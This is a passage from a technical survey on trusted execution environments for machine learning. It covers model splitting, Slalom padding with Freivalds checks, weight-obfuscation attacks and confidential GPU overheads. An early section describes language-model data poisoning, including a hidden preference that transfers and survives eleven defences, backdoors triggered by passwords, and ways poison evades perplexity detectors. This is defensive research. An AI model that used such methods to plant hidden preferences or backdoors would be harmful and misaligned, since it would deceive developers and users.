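These designs show each owner which code will process the data, but the results may still reveal too much. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) found that a language model inside a TEE can leak one party's private text through its answers, so they added a monitor that rewrites suspicious outputs. Pooling data also makes poisoned records harder to spot, because no owner can look at the others' records. Gu and colleagues describe this as a conflict between keeping data confidential and holding contributors accountable for what they submit.

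### A genuine record with a wrong label

Suppose a hospital uses every protection described above, and a radiologist there mistakenly labels a chest scan "healthy" when it shows a tumour.

| Protection | What it confirms | Why the wrong label passes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from the scanner | This scanner took the image, and nobody has altered it | The radiologist added the label afterwards |
| Hash of the dataset | The image and label are the ones the hospital supplied | The label was wrong before the hospital computed the hash |
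| Filter inside a TEE | The agreed program processed the record | "Healthy" is a valid label |
| Clean room | Only approved code used the record | The other owners cannot see the image |

All four checks concern provenance, meaning where the record came from and who has handled it. None tests whether the label is true. The radiologist could also sign the label, but that would only identify who made the mistake. Someone has to compare the label with independent evidence, such as a second opinion or a biopsy, to discover the mistake. Mo and colleagues make the same point about human labels in general, and add that an attacker can corrupt even unlabelled data by staging what a sensor records.

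Provenance is more useful after a model has made an error. Once training ends, CalTrain passes every training example through the model and stores a fingerprint of each, linked to its contributor. When the model makes a wrong prediction, investigators use the fingerprints to find the training examples responsible and ask the contributors to hand them over. In a test with published poisoned data, Gu and colleagues correctly identified poisoned and mislabelled examples. But investigators can only use the method once they notice an error, and a backdoor may not cause one until the attacker uses it.

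Reviewers can also check a random sample of the data before training. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarks, shows that if fewer than 95% of the records are good, the probability that 100 randomly chosen records all pass is below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Sampling can therefore detect widespread carelessness, but it is unlikely to detect a small amount of deliberate poisoning. If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have only a 0.025% chance of containing at least one.

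### Running poisoning detectors inside the TEE

An automatic detector can examine every record instead of a sample, and inside a TEE it can do so without exposing the data to anyone. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) says that TEEs can efficiently check whether datasets are trustworthy. Mo and colleagues more cautiously treat such detectors as a subject for further research. The TEE can prove that the agreed detector ran on the agreed data, but it does not make the detector more accurate.

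Detectors may not stop attacks on training data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, instructed a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while answering general questions concisely. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target and trained other models on the rest, and those models also came to favour it. None of the eleven defences they tried on the data reliably stopped this. One defence used a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked to screen the answers, and another used a model to paraphrase all of them.

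Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. The attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that success depended on the number. The attack therefore suits a dishonest supplier of a whole fine-tuning dataset better than someone who plants comments on the web.

Simpler detectors can fail because they look for the wrong sign. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes text with unusually high perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text is harder to predict. With false alarms limited to 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones, with a median perplexity of 59 against 233 in one dataset. Removing the most predictable text would have worked much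 better on that dataset, but a defender would have to know that in advance. *TraceGuard* (2026) notes that attackers can also adapt to reduce the differences that detectors rely on. Attestation may help them do so, because contributors who want to verify a detector will usually ask to inspect its code, and a dishonest contributor can then test poison against it.

A detector also has to be very accurate when a few hundred documents are enough for an attack. If an attacker gets 5,000 poisoned documents into a collection and the detector finds 95% of them, 250 remain. If it also wrongly flags 5% of clean documents, it would discard about 5 million from a collection of 100 million. Hu and colleagues conclude that screening an agent's commands before they run is more practical. Draganov and colleagues had some success auditing the finished model, though the audits worked less well when the hidden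 preference appeared only after a password.

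## Splitting a model between an enclave and untrusted hardware

For years, most useful models did not fit inside a TEE, so researchers split them. The enclave ran the sensitive part of the computation, and an ordinary processor or GPU under the host's control ran the rest.

### The memory limit and what became of it

VGG16, a standard image classifier from 2014, has about 550 MB of weights, more than four times the 128 MB that the first SGX chips could protect. TrustZone systems usually protect even less. An enclave can encrypt data and swap it out to ordinary memory until it is needed, but Mo and colleagues report that swapping can slow machine learning by 100 to 1,000 times.

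Enclaves were also slow at arithmetic. They could not use a GPU, and in *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found that running a neural network on several processor threads inside SGX was barely faster than running it on one. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that an unprotected GPU handled at least 50 times as many inputs per second as an enclave.

Later server chips removed the memory limit but left much of the speed gap. Intel raised SGX's limit by changing how it encrypts memory, and newer versions of SGX let an enclave add memory while it runs. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) conclude that computing speed is now the main bottleneck on servers. SGX on personal computers and TrustZone on phones are still short of both memory and speed.

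### Dividing by layer or by feature map

Each layer of a neural network works on the output of the one before, so a designer can cut the network between two layers and keep only one side in the enclave. The designer can also run every layer in the enclave, loading each one when the previous one has finished. This suits inference because the data only move forward.

Convolutional layers, which image models use, need a finer division because they produce large grids of numbers called feature maps, and a single layer's maps can strain a small enclave's memory. The enclave can process the maps in sections or a few channels at a time, which saves memory but takes longer because the pieces no longer run in parallel. Occlumency, an SGX system from 2019, divides the work by channel and loads weights on demand. It keeps the whole computation in the enclave, and Mo and colleagues' survey lists it as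 about 72% slower than an unprotected processor.

If only some layers fit in the enclave, which ones to put there depends on what the owner wants to hide. The first layers' outputs still carry much of the original input, so an observer may be able to reconstruct a photograph from them. Keeping these layers inside protects inputs. The last layers learn features more specific to the training data, so keeping them inside makes membership inference harder.

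*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) applied the second idea to users' devices. It placed selected layers in TrustZone and left the rest outside, which kept the overhead low. Splitting adds more overhead in training than in inference because more data cross the boundary, and the survey puts the increase at roughly 10% to 20%.

### Slalom: multiply outside, check inside

Slalom divides the work by type of operation instead of by layer. Nearly all the computation in a neural network is linear, meaning multiplication by a matrix of weights. In VGG16, the non-linear steps between these multiplications take about 1.5% of the computing time. Slalom keeps the non-linear steps in the enclave, disguises the input to each multiplication, and sends the multiplication to the GPU.

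The disguise is a random pad, and it works because (x + r)W = xW + rW. If the enclave already knows rW, it can subtract it from the GPU's answer and obtain xW. Slalom first rounds all inputs and weights to whole numbers and does the arithmetic modulo a prime, so that numbers wrap round to zero when they reach it. Its prime is 2²⁴ − 3, but 101 is enough for an example. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and these values:

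x = (3, 5), W = [2 1; 3 4], xW = (21, 23)

The semicolon separates the rows of W. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. Before any input arrives, the enclave picks a random pad r = (99, 40) and computes rW = (318, 259), which is (15, 57) modulo 101.
2. When the input arrives, the enclave adds the pad. The sum is (102, 45), or (1, 45) modulo 101, and the enclave sends this to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies by W and returns (137, 181), or (36, 80).
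4. The enclave subtracts (15, 57) and gets (21, 23), the correct output.
5. The enclave checks the result, applies the non-linear step and starts the next layer with a new pad.

The GPU receives only (1, 45). Every pad is equally likely, so these numbers could come from any input. In practice, the enclave generates its pads with a cryptographic random number generator, so the input's secrecy depends on that generator.

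The check in step 5 is an algorithm that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. It catches a wrong product without repeating the multiplication. The enclave chooses a secret random vector s and computes Ws in advance. For an output y, it then tests whether

y · s = x · (Ws)

With s = (4, 7), Ws is (15, 40). The left side is 21 × 4 + 23 × 7 = 245 and the right side is 3 × 15 + 5 × 40 = 245, so the result passes. If the host altered the GPU's answer so that the enclave obtained (21, 24), the left side would be 252. The two sides would then be 50 and 43 modulo 101, so the enclave would stop.

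A wrong answer can pass only by luck. Let d be the difference between the returned output and the true one. The test passes when d · s = 0. If d has a non-zero entry, then for any choice of the other entries of s, at most one value of the matching entry makes the sum zero. If the enclave draws each entry of s from a set of |S| values and repeats the check k times with fresh vectors, then

Pr(a wrong result passes) ≤ 1 / |S|ᵏ

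In the example, the chance that a wrong result passes the check is at most 1 in 101. Slalom draws from about a million values and checks each layer twice, which reduces the chance to about 1 in a trillion per layer. For a network of 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh put the host's chance of getting any wrong result accepted at less than 1 in 22 billion.

Once Ws is ready, the check needs one multiplication for each entry of x and y. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is 8,192 multiplications, compared with about 16.8 million for the layer itself. Without preparation, checking the product of two n × n matrices takes 3n² multiplications, while computing it by the ordinary method takes n³. Having Ws ready also means the enclave doesn't have to hold W while it serves requests, which reduces the memory VGG16 needs there from 550 MB to 36 MB.

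Compared with running VGG16 entirely inside SGX, Slalom was up to 20.3 times as fast when it only verified results and 10.7 times as fast when it also hid the inputs. With both protections, it ran a variant of MobileNet, a compact model with far less arithmetic in each layer, 4.1 times as fast. Rounding reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

These speeds exclude the time spent preparing the pads. The enclave must compute a separate product rW for each pad, so it does as much multiplication beforehand as it saves later. Tramèr and Boneh suggest the method for services that receive requests at irregular intervals, so the enclave can prepare pads during quiet periods. Training is harder because the weights change after every batch, which makes the prepared products useless. Some later designs for training check a random sample of rounds instead.

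Slalom also gives the GPU the real weights, so it hides a user's input from the host but exposes the model. This does not matter when the host owns the model or the model is public.

Origami, described in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019), reduces the overhead of padding by applying Slalom's method to only the first layers. It runs the remaining layers, including their non-linear steps, openly on the GPU once an observer could no longer reconstruct the input. Mo and colleagues' survey lists speed-ups of 2 to 15 times. Slalom's pads work against any reconstruction method, but Origami's protection depends on how good the observer's method is.

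### What the exposed layers give away

When the host is the phone's owner, the secret is the model, not the input. DarkneTZ and similar systems rely on the assumption that the layers outside the enclave are of little use without the hidden ones. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *No Privacy Left Outside* and found it wrong.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 systems that divide work between a TEE and a GPU, sorted ten of them into five types, and attacked one of each type. Their attacker knows that most companies fine-tune a public model on private data, so the public model is a good substitute for the layers the attacker cannot see. The attacker combines it with the exposed weights and adjusts the result using a few queries to the protected model, numbering less than 1% of its training data.

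The table gives averages over three image models and four datasets. A value of 1 means the attacker did no better than against a model entirely inside the TEE.

| Design | What the TEE held in the test | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03× | 1.34× |
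| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights and the non-linear layers | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear layers, with the others disguised | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| TEESlice (Zhang and colleagues' own design) | All weights trained on private data | 1.23× | 1.00× |

When DarkneTZ protected a ResNet18 model trained to sort images into 100 classes, the attacker's stolen copy was 70.1% accurate. A copy of the unprotected model was 81.6% accurate, and the attacker reached at most 15.4% against full shielding. ShadowNet did worst because the attacker recovered 95% of its disguised weights.

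In the membership column, full shielding held the attacker to 50%, no better than guessing, partly because the protected model returned only a label, without a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues justify this setup by checking 24 popular Android apps, all of which returned only labels. A model that returned more than a label would leak more, even inside a TEE.

Putting more layers in the TEE helps, but the number needed is hard to predict. To bring membership inference down to the level of full shielding, the TEE had to do 16.5% of the computation on average when shielding started from the output end, and 68.5% when it started from the input end. This difference supports the idea that the last layers hold most of the information about membership. Preventing model theft took 82% and 95% respectively, which removes most of the benefit of splitting. The amount also varied unpredictably. With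 shielding from the output end, one model needed all of its computation in the TEE for two datasets and only 39% for the other two.

### Separating the private weights before training

According to Zhang and colleagues, these designs fail because they divide the model after training it. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so every layer outside the TEE carries some private information. TEESlice divides the model before training it on the private data. It uses a public model as a fixed backbone and attaches small pieces, called slices, between its layers. Only the slices learn from the private data. The training procedure starts with many slices and removes the least important ones as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

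The slices and the non-linear steps then run in the TEE, and the backbone's multiplications run on the GPU. Slalom's pads hide the data passing between the two, and Freivalds' check verifies the GPU's results. Slalom exposes the weights, but this does no harm here because anyone can download the backbone.

With TEESlice, the TEE did about 5% of the computation on average. On a desktop computer with SGX and an older NVIDIA gaming card, TEESlice ran 6 to 47 times as fast as a model entirely inside SGX. For VGG16 on one dataset, it processed 73 images a second, compared with 1.6 entirely inside SGX and 103 with no protection. Accuracy hardly changed on average, although it fell from 79.9% to 76.8% for the ResNet18 model with 100 classes.

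TEESlice needs a suitable public model and a new round of training. A company that trained its model from scratch has no public part to put on the GPU. For large language models, the closest equivalent to a slice is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Keeping every adapter in the TEE requires constant traffic with the GPU, so *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shields only the adapters that would help a thief most and moves the rest outside. This is faster, but it again exposes some privately trained weights, and the owner has to judge correctly which ones are safe to expose.

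### Disguised weights and the attacks on them

In another group of designs, the TEE alters all the large weight matrices to hide them before the GPU receives them, then corrects the GPU's results. Adding a completely random matrix R to the weights would hide them well, but to correct the result for an input x, the TEE would have to compute xR, which is as much work as the original multiplication. Practical designs therefore use alterations with a simple structure that the TEE can undo with little computation.

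Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that seven published schemes use only four operations. They reorder the columns of the matrix (Π), rescale them (D), change a small number of entries (S), or add a low-rank matrix (L), which is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. Any efficient combination of these operations can take the form

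(W + S + L) D Π

A low-rank matrix can alter every entry of W and still take little computation to correct for. If both matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and the low-rank one has rank 2, the correction takes about 16,000 multiplications per input vector instead of 16.8 million. But the structure that makes a disguise easy to correct for also helps attackers, and researchers have broken several schemes since 2025.

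In August 2025, *Game of Arrows*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, attacked five methods of disguising weights on four language models. Comparing the disguised weights with those of the public original recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. The paper proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which resisted the paper's own attack. *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, also published in 2025, proposed covering all the weights with low-rank masks. It reported that inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times for a model entirely inside a TEE, and that attackers trying to steal the model did no better than against full shielding.

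Researchers soon broke both designs. In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, using only the public original model and the disguised weights, without querying the protected model. They recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden column order in all six tests. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the protected ones on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

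ArrowCloak came with an argument that breaking it would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction, because it rewrites the scheme to look like LWE without showing that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve LWE. Raising the mask's rank from 64 to 512 reduced the rebuilt model's agreement with the original from 96% to 48%, but the attackers still recovered 99.98% of the column order, and the TEE had to do more correction.

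A month later, Zhou and colleagues presented one attack on the whole family, including ArrowCloak, LoRO and a scheme called TSQP, and extracted close copies of the protected models. The attack worked even when the disguise changed between rounds. They also proposed a defence that adds two operations to the four and, on average, reduced the copies' accuracy to the level expected under full shielding. They tested this defence only against their existing attack, not one adapted to it, and do not claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack its designers had in mind, so other people need to test the new defence.

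All of these attacks start from a public model related to the private one, so a model trained from scratch is less exposed to them. The attack that Saini and colleagues published in February 2026 needs no related public model and instead exploits the reuse of pads. In the design they studied, the TEE pads its data before sending them to the GPU, as in Slalom. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, they found that the first word of an answer took 187 seconds to appear when the TEE prepared fresh pads on demand, compared with 3.6 seconds when it made pads by combining ten stored ones. Pads combined from so few stored ones are not really random. Saini and colleagues used this to recover the secrets protecting one layer in about six minutes, and repeating the attack layer by layer reveals the whole model.

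The same shortcut undermined the integrity checks in SOTER and TSQP. These systems hide test inputs with known answers among the real inputs, but they mix the test inputs from a small stored set. Saini and colleagues could tell test inputs from real ones, which would let a host answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. They ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols rather than the original software, but the flaw is in the mathematics and doesn't depend on a particular implementation.

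Slalom avoids both problems. It uses each pad only once, and the vector s in Freivalds' check never leaves the enclave, so the host cannot study it. However, Slalom requires the preparation described earlier, which is heavy for a language model because every new word needs a fresh pad at each padded layer. Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that existing disguises face the same trade-off, because those with security guarantees are slow and the efficient ones are insecure.

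### Where splitting still matters

A confidential GPU on a recent server can hold the whole model, which leaves little reason to split it. But Liu and colleagues note that mature support for confidential GPUs is mostly limited to recent NVIDIA server chips. Older data-centre cards, gaming cards and most small devices lack this protection.

On this hardware, the right method depends on what needs protection. Slalom's approach is still sound for hiding inputs or checking results when the host is allowed to see the model. TEESlice has the best evidence for protecting a fine-tuned version of a public model. Disguising the weights may slow down a casual thief, but given the attacks of 2025 and 2026, an owner should not rely on it to protect a valuable model.

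Language models on phones may soon not need splitting either. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs an entire language model inside TrustZone and shares the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a chip for machine learning, between the model and ordinary apps. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 8 GB at one byte per parameter, and phones have at most 24 GB of memory in total. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps, but allocating it on demand and loading the encrypted model delays the first word by up to 11.6 seconds. *TZ-LLM* avoids most of this delay by computing with the first layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones.

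To share the NPU safely, TZ-LLM places in TrustZone only the driver code that launches protected jobs. That code is about 1,000 lines long, while the full driver and the system code it depends on exceed 60,000. In tests on a development board, the first word took 5% to 28% longer on average to appear than with a similarly optimised but unprotected system, and later words came 1% to 5% more slowly.

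These figures suggest that a phone can protect a whole language model with tolerable overhead. But an app developer can't adopt the design alone, because it changes the phone's operating system and the software inside TrustZone. Phone makers control this software and, as Mo and colleagues note, give outsiders only limited access to it.

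## Running whole models on confidential virtual machines and GPUs

When a server protects the whole model, a confidential virtual machine prepares the data and sends commands, and a confidential GPU does most of the arithmetic. They communicate over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. This link is the weak point because the host controls it. The virtual machine therefore has to check that it is connected to a genuine GPU, and the two have to encrypt what they exchange.

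### Joining the processor and the GPU

Researchers designed protected GPUs before anyone sold them. Graviton (2018) changed the part of the GPU that receives commands, but it was tested only by emulation because NVIDIA's chips are closed. HIX (2019) changed the connection to the GPU instead, and did not protect against physical attacks on that connection or on GPU memory. Designers had more freedom with other accelerators, and in 2023 ITX added a TEE to Graphcore's IPU, a chip for machine learning. The first commercial confidential GPUs came from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

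NVIDIA publishes only an overview of how these GPUs protect data. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They recorded the messages between NVIDIA's driver and an H100 and compared them with the company's patents. The GPU reaches a trusted state in four steps:

1. Small security processors inside the GPU start first. They check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before it runs.
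2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees a master secret with the GPU. They use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, and derive 44 keys from the secret for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU closes most of its memory and control registers to the host. An administrator can normally read and change both over PCIe.
4. A verifier in the virtual machine requests a signed report with 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. It checks the signature and certificates much as it would for an AMD processor, then compares the measurements with a list that it downloads from NVIDIA.

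Gu and colleagues tested the third step by trying to read about 4.2 million register addresses from the host. About 8% returned a value with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 addresses did with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them open is safe.

A remote customer needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a verification service checks the two chips' reports together, and the customer then releases the model's decryption key. The verifier also has to confirm that the GPU's report comes from the GPU attached to this virtual machine, because an attacker could otherwise substitute a report from another GPU.

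### One batch from disk to GPU and back

Suppose a hospital trains an image model on this machine, in batches of 1,024 pictures. At 224 by 224 pixels and three bytes per pixel, a batch takes up 154 MB. It travels as follows:

1. The host hands the virtual machine encrypted blocks from the disk. The virtual machine decrypts them into its private memory with a key it received after attestation.
2. The GPU cannot read that private memory. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine therefore encrypts the batch again, using a method that also reveals tampering, and copies it to a staging area in ordinary memory called a bounce buffer.
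3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted batch over PCIe, checks it, decrypts it and writes it to the closed part of GPU memory. Each channel keeps a counter, so the check fails if the host sends an old batch again.
4. The virtual machine sends the commands that start the computation, also in protected form.
5. The GPU computes on the unencrypted pictures. Its compute units cannot reach memory outside the closed region while they do so.
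6. The copy engine encrypts the results and puts them in the bounce buffer. The virtual machine checks and decrypts them.

The GPU does not encrypt its own memory. That memory sits in the same package as the GPU's processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it.

Encrypted transfers from processor to GPU are much slower than ordinary ones. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured 55.7 GB/s on a B300 without protection and 4 to 11 GB/s with it. At those speeds, the hospital's batch would take 14 to 39 milliseconds instead of 3. These figures are for pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. Ordinary memory is usually slower, but in confidential mode it was faster, reaching 15 GB/s, so developers should use it in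 that mode despite the usual advice to use pinned memory.

A large training step can take seconds, so a few extra milliseconds per batch may hardly matter. The delay is more noticeable when a server loads a model. Reading 80 GB of weights takes about 8 seconds at 10 GB/s, compared with 1.4 seconds at full speed. The weights then stay on the GPU.

### Measured costs of inference

Published figures for speed loss range from about 1% to roughly half. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the smaller losses on an H100, and this loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

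Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented H100 with many requests running at once. They report throughput gaps of 11.5% to 20.2% relative to the slower, confidential speed, which is a loss of about 10% to 17% relative to the unprotected speed. With 32 simultaneous requests to their larger model, only the confidential server was full, so the median wait for the first word was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection. A company that plans its capacity from an average percentage slowdown could miss this delay.

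In the *EnclaveX* benchmarks on an H200, the throughput overhead was 35% to 63%, and the time between tokens rose by 35% to 74%. A 35% longer wait between tokens means about 26% fewer tokens per second, so the throughput overhead is probably calculated relative to the confidential speed.

The figures below for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, come from NVIDIA and three smaller companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Confidential.ai published *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs models for customers inside TEEs, and Yin and Wang (2026) work at Phala.

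| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B, many requests at once | 10–17% lower throughput (recalculated) |
| *EnclaveX* | One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, batches of 1 to 64 | 35–63% throughput overhead |
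| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Language-model serving | 13–27% lower throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, stock software | 34–39% lower throughput |
| The same paper | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, tuned software | 1.5% lower throughput on four, about 3% on eight |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, stock software | 49–118% more time per token |
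| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, tuned software | 1–7.5% lower throughput |

NVIDIA's headline figure is "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is near the favourable end of its own results. The three smaller companies also have a reason to report low overhead, but all of them published some unfavourable results. They agree that the arithmetic itself runs at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed.

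### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from fixed delays. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the processor may submit hundreds of small programs to the GPU. Confidential.ai measured 3.45 microseconds per submission without protection and 15.7 with it, so

added time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds

The company checked this with a 9-billion-parameter model on one B200. The serving software, vLLM, made about 185 submissions per step. With eight requests in the batch, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, an increase of 2.28 milliseconds, or 50%. A larger batch needs more arithmetic but about the same number of submissions. If the unprotected step took 15 milliseconds, the same 2.28 milliseconds would add only 15%.

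Developers can also reduce the number of submissions by using a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of them once and replays it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the submissions separately, and 1.04 times as long when it replayed one recording.

Reading each new token back to the processor also causes a delay. Normally the GPU copies the token in the background while the processor prepares the next step. In confidential mode the copy has to pass through the bounce buffer, and the program waits for it. For Qwen3-8B with 64 simultaneous requests, this wait reduced GPU utilisation from 74% to 57% and throughput by 39%. Moving the copy to a separate thread removes most of the wait. With that change and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 ran within 1% of its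 normal speed for 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers.

On a single GPU, whether the overhead is closer to 1% or 40% depends mostly on software. NVIDIA advertises that customers can move any model into confidential mode without changing code. The model will run, but it may have the higher overhead if the customer leaves the serving software unchanged. Some standard optimisations also become less useful. Speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, adds trips between processor and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

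Confidential mode also slows communication between GPUs when a model needs several of them. In a common arrangement called tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs combine their results over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. In Confidential.ai's tests, confidential mode reduced the bandwidth of these operations by about 10%, and a short message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

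Encryption may not be the main reason for the delay. Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted even in confidential mode, yet Verma and Drean measured a similar fixed delay on both generations, 9 to 13 microseconds per exchange on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They attribute it to set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware. Blackwell also treats the switch between the GPUs as untrusted, so the switch can no longer add up the GPUs' results. Hopper still allows this, but its users have to trust the switch and the wiring.

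The effect of this traffic depends on the request. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they read a prompt and much less for each word of the answer. With eight B200s, prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, Confidential.ai found a loss of 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and about 3% for answers of 2,048. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the smaller loss and kept 94% of the throughput. A service that gives short answers to long prompts should expect a larger loss than the headline figures.

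### Training on several GPUs

Training involves heavier traffic between GPUs. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the GPUs then add up their gradients. They usually do this by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, one such exchange takes 2(n − 1) steps, and in each step a GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If the software makes k exchanges per training iteration, the number of cryptographic operations on each GPU is

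4k(n − 1)

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, used this count to explain large slowdowns. On four GPUs, ResNet-50, an image classifier, made 5 exchanges that needed 60 operations, while GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, made 142 exchanges that needed 1,704 operations. Iterations took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending gradients in fewer, larger pieces reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times.

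Those results now look too pessimistic. NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption routines and ran them as ordinary GPU programs. They compared the routines with a real confidential H100, but only in single-GPU training, which has no traffic between GPUs. GPT-2-XL also processed only one example per GPU at a time, so there was little computation to offset the delays.

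Confidential.ai measured training on eight B200s with NVIDIA's own NVLink encryption. For a model with 41 billion parameters, a step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, an overhead of 13%. The overhead was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The first model's overhead rose to 24% with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

Fine-tuning can lose more throughput. Verma and Drean fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on eight B300s and lost 21% of throughput when they updated all the weights and 30% when they trained only a LoRA adapter. The loss was larger with the adapter because the amount of arithmetic fell while the fixed delays stayed the same. They ran each test only once per mode, so small differences may be noise.

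None of these measurements covers more than one server. In confidential mode, a GPU cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so gradients sent to another server have to pass through both machines' CPUs. Companies train their largest models on thousands of GPUs, and results from eight do not show how much confidential mode would slow that training.

### What outsiders can inspect

NVIDIA has opened the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools, so Gu and colleagues could modify the driver to log its activity. They could not read the GPU's firmware or the main libraries of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs. Those libraries handle most of a program's data, including training examples and weights. The account of the hospital's batch above is therefore partly inferred from the encryption calls and keys they observed. Confidential.ai found supporting evidence when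 it copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU and counted decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, about what one would expect if all the data crossed encrypted.

Gu and colleagues found that, on the paths they could observe, NVIDIA encrypts the contents of most commands and transfers but leaves some of the surrounding information readable. A host can see when the driver sends commands to the GPU's control processor. It can also change the markers that show which command comes next, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. The host could also tamper with the unprotected signal that the GPU has finished erasing old data. The team reported these flaws to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the surrounding information too.

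A successful attestation shows that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA approved, because NVIDIA supplies the expected measurements. The firmware's code is closed, so outsiders still cannot check it for mistakes.

The GPU driver and the serving software add to the already large trusted computing base of a confidential virtual machine, and an intruder who takes over the virtual machine also gains control of the GPU. SGX would leave out much of this code, and it isn't necessarily slower. When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel processors without a GPU, SGX reduced throughput by 5% to 6%, compared with 6% to 11% for a TDX virtual machine, but they found TDX considerably easier to use. Customers who want a confidential GPU can't choose SGX, because NVIDIA's design works only with a confidential virtual machine.

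### What "end-to-end" means in EnclaveX

*EnclaveX* is designed to reduce the number of people a customer has to trust inside the virtual machine. Many companies manage their programs with Kubernetes, software that distributes them across servers. A Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data, even though the hardware keeps the host out.

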